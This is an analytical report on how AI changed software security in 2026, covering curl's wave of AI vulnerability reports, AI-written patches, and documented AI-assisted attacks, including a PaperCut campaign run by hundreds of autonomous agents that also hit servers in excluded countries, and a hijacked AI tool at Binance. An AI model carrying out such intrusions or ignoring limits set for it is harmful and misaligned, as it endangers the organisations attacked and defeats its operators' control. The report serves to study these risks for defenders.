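The best maintainer's account of each stage of the work comes from Daniel Stenberg, founder of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week. Most reports were wrong, and assessing one took from hours to several days.

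At first, AI made the reports curl received worse. Some described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened, and curl stopped paying bounties on February 1, 2026. Then the models improved. By October, the reports were "typically accurate and correct" (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*), so the team could no longer dismiss them. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026 describes about ten new reports a day over several days, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier.

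Better reports also take longer to handle. A maintainer can reject an invented crash in minutes, but a plausible claim about real code needs careful study. If each report takes four hours, ten a day would occupy five people full time. Several of the reports may describe the same flaw, because many people run similar tools on curl.

From October 26, the curl project asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers were overloaded. Over 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity, so most reports would now be public from the start. He admits that the change gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the fix, and sees no way to avoid this.

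In November, curl received its first batch from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for sending unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. One email listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no effect on security | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
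| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but these results look far worse than the 94% of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed for Anthropic. Reviewers and maintainers disagree about which problems count as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix, for example because ordinary use never reaches the code. Curl has also raised its threshold for low severity. Severity ratings differ too. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

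The models are good at finding mistakes but weaker at judging whether a mistake matters, which depends on how people use the software. Stenberg complains that many of the bugs need a sequence of options that no real program would choose. A maintainer still has to work out whether each bug matters.

Funding for this work is arriving mostly as computing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations. Credits can pay for some of the checking but not for volunteers' time.

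### Letting AI write the fix

Automated repair has done best where a company changes its own code. Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, helped businesses patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, compared with 97 open-source patches on the dashboard at the same date. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that a business can accept a change to its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a coordinated announcement. The figures don't show how many proposed fixes the businesses rejected or how many accepted fixes later caused trouble.

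At curl, several of the 45 reports came with a patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the batch arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open. According to Stenberg's slides, the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the flaw, so even perfect patches would remove only a small part of the work.

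Patches also need checking because a wrong one can make software less safe. One of curl's 45 reports proposed replacing correct code with code that had the flaw the report warned about. The Hacker News points to demonstrations by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. Maintainers catch such mistakes in review, which is the step with the fewest people.

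### What a published patch reveals

Each patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The Firefox and Windows experiment showed that a strong model can turn that information into an exploit within hours, so mass patching makes some owners less safe until they install the patches.

Suppose a program has one undiscovered flaw, and attackers have a 6% chance each year of finding it on their own, about the rate the RAND study implies. Over ten years the chance is 46%. Now the maker finds the flaw and publishes a patch, and attackers have an exploit a day later. An owner who installs the patch at once is safe from the flaw for good. An owner who waits 60 days is exposed to the exploit for almost two months and is then safe. An owner who never installs it remains exposed to a flaw that attackers might not have found for a decade.

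Patching still helps slow owners in the long run, and the case for it gets stronger as attackers get better at finding flaws. If AI raised attackers' yearly chance of finding the flaw from 6% to 50%, leaving it alone would be a bad choice for almost everyone, though an owner who never patches loses at either rate.

A large batch of fixes is less dangerous than it may seem from its size, because one update installs all of them. Someone who skips the update leaves every known flaw in the batch open, 271 in the case of Firefox 150, but an attacker needs only a few useful ones.

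Software makers can also limit what a patch reveals. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. It also groups flaws that its own staff find under shared CVE numbers, and the three shared records for Firefox 150 covered 316 flaws. CVE counts therefore understate how many flaws AI has helped remove, at least at Mozilla.

Publicity also leads people to look for more flaws in open-source projects. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces its fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches for similar mistakes nearby and for gaps in the fixes. These researchers report what they find, but attackers can run the same search and keep the results secret.

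Attackers have so far made little visible use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck had seen attacks on two of the 442 CVEs it credits to the company, or 0.45%, about a third of the rate it sees across all flaws. This is only weak evidence against the worst fears about mass patching, because many of the flaws became public recently and others are still secret.

### Whether the flaws are running out

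If defenders are using up the stock of flaws, the rough period will end. Chauvin estimates that searchers have already found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in reviewed code, and he concludes that no future model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did. By his estimate, a perfect search of the same code would find the remaining 20% to 30%, fewer than half as many as searchers have already found.

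At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described how he and his students used AI models to scan the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for flaws. According to WeLiveSecurity, their benchmark was a report that Mythos had found 479 flaws in the kernel. Their first attempt, with older GPT models, found about 300. Organizing the models' work more like Mythos's raised the total to about 600, and training them on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could report them.

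If 479 had been 70% to 80% of the kernel's flaws, the total would have been between 600 and 680. A weaker family of models found far more than that once people changed the method. This fits the objection that better tools keep enlarging the set of flaws a searcher can find. However, Chauvin's estimate covers only severe flaws, and the Arizona totals don't separate those. Kernel maintainers also can't have confirmed flaws that the team had not yet reported.

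Curl shows the same trend in the number of flaws but the opposite trend in severity. One search by a strong model clearly did not find all of curl's vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), a security company that sells a competing scanner, says that news of Mythos Preview's single find in curl prompted a wave of research that led to 18 CVEs in one release, a record for the project. AISLE found six, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl. Thirteen more confirmed flaws were pending in October, and OSS Scanner added five in November.

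But Stenberg also reports that new findings tend to be less serious. All five from OSS Scanner were low severity. In code inspected as heavily as curl, severe flaws may be running low while minor ones show no sign of running out, which is roughly what Chauvin predicts.

Firefox has had less time. After the April fixes, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's old flaws, and 180 of the 271 flaws it fixed were of high severity, so it was still finding serious ones. If later scans of the same files find fewer, that would suggest the old flaws are running out. Mozilla also plans to scan each change as programmers submit it, which would keep new flaws from replacing the ones it fixes.

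Totals across many projects are harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 severe flaws in open-source code by February. In May, Anthropic projected about 3,900 from Mythos Preview. The number of candidate flaws of all severities from Mythos Preview then grew 65% by November. Anthropic was scanning more code over time, and new projects would add flaws to the total even if the old ones had none left, so this growth doesn't show that the stock of flaws is expanding.

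The ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, about 23% of the entries Anthropic had published. Garrity had warned that others would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If that explains most of the duplicates, independent searchers found nearly a quarter of the same flaws within months. That is more than the 6% to 20% a year in the pre-AI studies, but below the 50% at which more searching starts to help defenders in the search model. Some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeats, and the sudden jump partly reflects bulk updates to the ledger.

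### Code that nobody scans

All of this evidence comes from software that somebody chose to search. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) accepts established projects that many people or much infrastructure depend on. New projects and most forks (separately maintained copies of an existing program) typically don't qualify. Anthropic designed the service for projects that can already keep up with their serious reports, so it least suits the most overloaded maintainers.

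A fork inherits the flaws of the original software. When the original's maintainers publish a fix, they also reveal the flaw, which remains open in every fork whose owner doesn't apply the fix. Chauvin also points to abandoned projects that still run on many systems, and to devices that can't accept updates. Scanning the original software more thoroughly makes these systems less safe, because it leads to more published fixes that they will never receive.

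As the attack surface grows, more code goes unscanned. Suppose each half of all software has 100 flaws, and defenders scan one half and remove 80 of its flaws. Of the 120 flaws that remain, 83% are in unscanned code. If the amount of unscanned software then doubles, along with its flaws, 220 flaws remain and 91% are in unscanned code. Users of the scanned half are much safer than before, but an attacker who doesn't care which system to break into will look for flaws in the unscanned software instead.

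## Documented attacks that used AI

Criminals can use AI agents to attack neglected systems too, and investigators have recovered enough evidence to reconstruct a few of these attacks. The most detailed record concerns PaperCut, a program schools and offices use to manage printing.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut's maker released patches for two serious flaws on August 27, 2026. GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers, had been tracking a server since early July. On August 31, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker according to GreyNoise, created an empty workspace on that server. Just under four hours later, the attacker's AI agents had written a working exploit and broken into a first real victim, in Australia. About two hours after that, the attacker controlled the victim's whole network.

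The main campaign started the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2, the attacker had entered at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 named organizations in 48 countries. The victims were not unusually slow to patch, since a patching half-life of 30 days leaves 89% of systems unpatched after five days.

The agents ran inside OpenAI's Codex, a program that lets a model write code and run commands, but the model came from DeepSeek. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay for an investment firm, describes the model as cheap and open-weight. Refusals by the leading American models would therefore not have stopped the campaign.

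The evidence that AI did the work is strong because it comes from the attacker's own files. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how the security company stopped an attack on a PaperCut server, traced it to the same source and found a folder the attacker had left open to the internet. The folder held progress notes written as if by an assistant working for a user, listing finished tasks, failures and next steps. One note recorded that a long scan had been "interrupted by user". In SC World's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, GreyNoise says "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous".

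Blackpoint saw no new exploitation technique. In its view, AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to research the flaws, debug the tools and keep track of hundreds of targets. One recovered file shows a run against 517 targets, and another sorts 291 failures by cause so that the next attempt could address each cause. The tools could retry failed targets for up to 100 rounds, while an attacker working by hand would probably have given up on most of them.

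The agents also broke into servers in countries on the attacker's exclusion list. GreyNoise found that the list named 28 countries, including Russia and China, and that 20 of the 440 servers were in those countries. Ezra and Zhang present this as agents ignoring an instruction. GreyNoise doesn't know the cause, and Blackpoint found that the attacker changed the list during the campaign, so some of those break-ins may have followed the instructions at the time.

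### How far the attacker got

GreyNoise counted the servers on which the attacker reached each stage.

| Stage | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Took login credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Took secrets of the operating system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

Full control means holding an account with authority over every other account and machine in the organization. The attacker never gained it at 97% of the servers, which at first seems to show that defense in depth worked well. In Lohn's blockade model, this would mean that all the layers behind the print server together failed only 3% of the time.

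Defenses only partly explain why so few networks were fully taken over, because the attacker didn't follow up on every victim. In the first hour of the main campaign, according to GreyNoise's timeline, the agents entered 78 organizations and the attacker gained full control of eight networks, or about one in ten. Among the more than 300 organizations the agents entered later, the attacker took over three more networks, or about one in a hundred. Unless the first 78 were unusually weak, most of the difference probably comes from the attacker's lack of follow-up. A persistent attacker may be able to take over more than one in ten.

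When the attacker did take over a network, it took between five and 144 minutes from the first break-in. A security team that needs a day to notice an intruder would have been far too late, so layers of defense that only delay an attacker would not have delayed this one long enough. The victims' earlier choices mattered more. Like other organizations, they had many entry points, but they had almost no defenses behind PaperCut. Some of the 12 had run it with administrator privileges or on the machine that controlled the whole network, and others had never installed patches for two flaws from 2021.

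Cloudflare's web firewall kept the agents out of one target, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still works against AI-run attacks. But the count is only current as of GreyNoise's last check. The attacker could later sell the credentials taken from 280 servers or use them to break into other systems. GreyNoise notes that earlier PaperCut break-ins by other groups led to extortion, but it doesn't know what this attacker planned.

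### An exploit that AI probably wrote

PaperCut's flaws were already public when the agents started. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent criminal groups that were planning a mass attack together. Their exploit bypassed the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The attacker still needed a valid password.

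Google has "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was full of explanations suited to a programming course, had neat textbook formatting, and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. On that point, Google argues that the flaw was a logic error, which language models detect more readily than older scanning tools do.

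Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in how the criminals implemented the exploit probably also interfered with its use. The case is evidence that criminals can use AI to obtain a zero-day, but not that they have profited from one.

Google also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Google judged that the group could not practically have built such a large collection of exploits without AI. This case is closer to the PaperCut pattern and to the growth in exploited n-days that Google counted later in the year.

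### Flaws that defenders' AI found first

Attackers can also benefit from AI that somebody else runs. In early 2026, a research agent called Hacktron AI autonomously found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. According to Greig, Google saw one group exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven days. The intruders stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

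Google offers no evidence that these six groups used AI to write their exploits, and four days is not unusually fast. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported that groups linked to China tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. AI's only certain contribution in the BeyondTrust case was finding the flaw. Otherwise, the flaw would have stayed open until somebody else found it, and that person might not have told the maker.

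PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known, and two flaws had been in its code for years. In August 2026, an audit paid for by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). The maintainers planned to publish the flaws and the patches on October 21, but a user of the Hacker News forum leaked some of the details on October 20 (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). French public bodies and the University of Vienna were among those that took websites offline until they could install the patches.

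One of Amazon's decoy systems had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, from an address that hid its owner. Amazon can't tell how the attacker learned of them. Someone preparing the patch may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently. Independent discovery is plausible because three parties had reported the same flaw to PHP within six weeks. AI could have helped with that discovery, but the recorded request doesn't show how its sender found the flaw.

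Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by that night. Almost none worked. Two days after the release, dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that they knew of no successful attack, and the security company Sophos had withdrawn a report of one. Most of the public exploits worked only in laboratory conditions, because real servers scramble the layout of a program's memory. VulnCheck's researchers had found a way around the scrambling, so the protection was likely to be temporary.

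The first confirmed break-ins came to light about a week after the patch. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that GreyNoise had seen six. The security company Dream described a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese group. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) calls the exploit AI-assisted. The attackers needed a Linux flaw as well as the PHP flaws to take full control of the firewall they were attacking. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports signs that intruders used AI agents in a separate case at a European government body. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that WordPress sites, which make up a large share of sites running PHP, had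 escaped as of October 30.

The PHP flaws show that time-to-exploit depends on whether it is measured to the first attempt or the first success. It was minus four days to the first attempt, but may have been closer to a week to the first known success. Owners needed that extra time to patch. A day after the release, the scanning company Censys counted about one million PHP services with a patched version and more than 41 million without. That is 2.4% patched, close to what a half-life of 30 days predicts for the first day. Owners of versions older than 8.2 will not get an official patch.

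### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record (November 2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*. Futurism (November 2026) reported that Binance's own investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

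The tool was Binance's own. Security executive Ori Segal argues that it was the only novel part of the attack and that every other step could have happened without AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, November 2026). If he is right, AI made the theft easier by adding to Binance's attack surface. An intruder who hijacks such a tool gains whatever access it has.

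Ezra and Zhang write that the theft went through one engineer's laptop and needed no new vulnerability. They cite it as a sign that AI is making every step of an attack cheaper, but the public account doesn't support that. Skilled thieves already spent months on a single very rich target before AI, and by the break-even condition the expected gain would have justified that labor many times over. Nobody has shown that the thieves would have failed without the tool.

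### Which attacks become public

These cases are a tiny sample of the year's attacks, and for most of the rest nobody knows whether AI was involved.

The sample also leans toward careless attackers. Blackpoint learned how the PaperCut agents worked because the attacker left a folder open. Google recognized the May exploit by comments that a careful criminal would have deleted. Moses reports that in October and November, criminals ran AI agents on ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing, and the agents included their working memory in requests to Amazon's decoys. An attacker who avoids these mistakes may look like one who didn't use AI. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, believes that for every zero-day traceable to AI there are "probably many more", which is reasonable but impossible to check.

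Most of the investigators work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives the industry a reason to publicize attacks in which AI played a dramatic part. This doesn't make the PaperCut findings doubtful, since two companies reached them from separate evidence. Early reports can also easily be wrong, as Sophos's quick retraction shows. The PaperCut folder is a rare record of failed attempts, but nobody knows how many earlier projects the attacker abandoned.

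### Comparison with WannaCry

The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 gives a rough idea of what attackers could do without AI. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, using an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency about a month before the outbreak. According to Ezra and Zhang, it disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts.

| | WannaCry, 2017 | PaperCut, 2026 |
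|---|---|---|
| Who built the exploit | A US intelligence agency | AI agents, in under four hours |
| Time from patch to attack | 59 days | 4 days |
| Known victims | Hundreds of thousands of computers | 440 servers |
| How it spread | By itself, from machine to machine | Agents worked through a list of targets |
| Treatment of each victim | The same | Adapted to what the agents found |

Attacks can reach many machines without AI. WannaCry reached several hundred times as many machines as the PaperCut agents did, although the comparison is a little unfair because far more computers ran Windows than PaperCut.

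Attacks did get faster, mostly because exploits took less time to build. Ezra and Zhang cite the RAND study's finding that professionals took a median of 22 days to build an exploit for a zero-day. The PaperCut agents had a published patch to study, but they built the exploit and used it on a real victim in less than a fiftieth of that time. The attack came four days after the patch, and most of that time passed before the attacker started. If the campaign had begun on the day of the patch, nearly every server would still have been vulnerable.

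The main evidence that more people can now carry out such attacks comes from another case. In early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within five weeks. The intruders exploited weak passwords and other poor security, and Amazon considered them unsophisticated. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reports that an attack on this scale would otherwise have required a larger and more skilled team. The PaperCut case is weaker evidence. That attacker had targeted other companies' products since at least July and reused a list of excluded countries from earlier campaigns, so AI may have made an experienced criminal more productive rather than enabling a new one.

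The victims of the WannaCry and PaperCut attacks look similar, and neither attacker seems to have picked them for their wealth. WannaCry hit hospitals because they had old, unpatched Windows machines, and 204 of the 440 PaperCut servers belonged to schools and other educational bodies because those are PaperCut's customers. After the break-in, WannaCry did the same thing to every computer it reached, while the PaperCut agents kept a separate record for each server and adjusted their next step to the network they found there. Before AI agents, attackers seldom used skilled labor on a school. In the PaperCut attack, one US high school lost control of its network in seven minutes.
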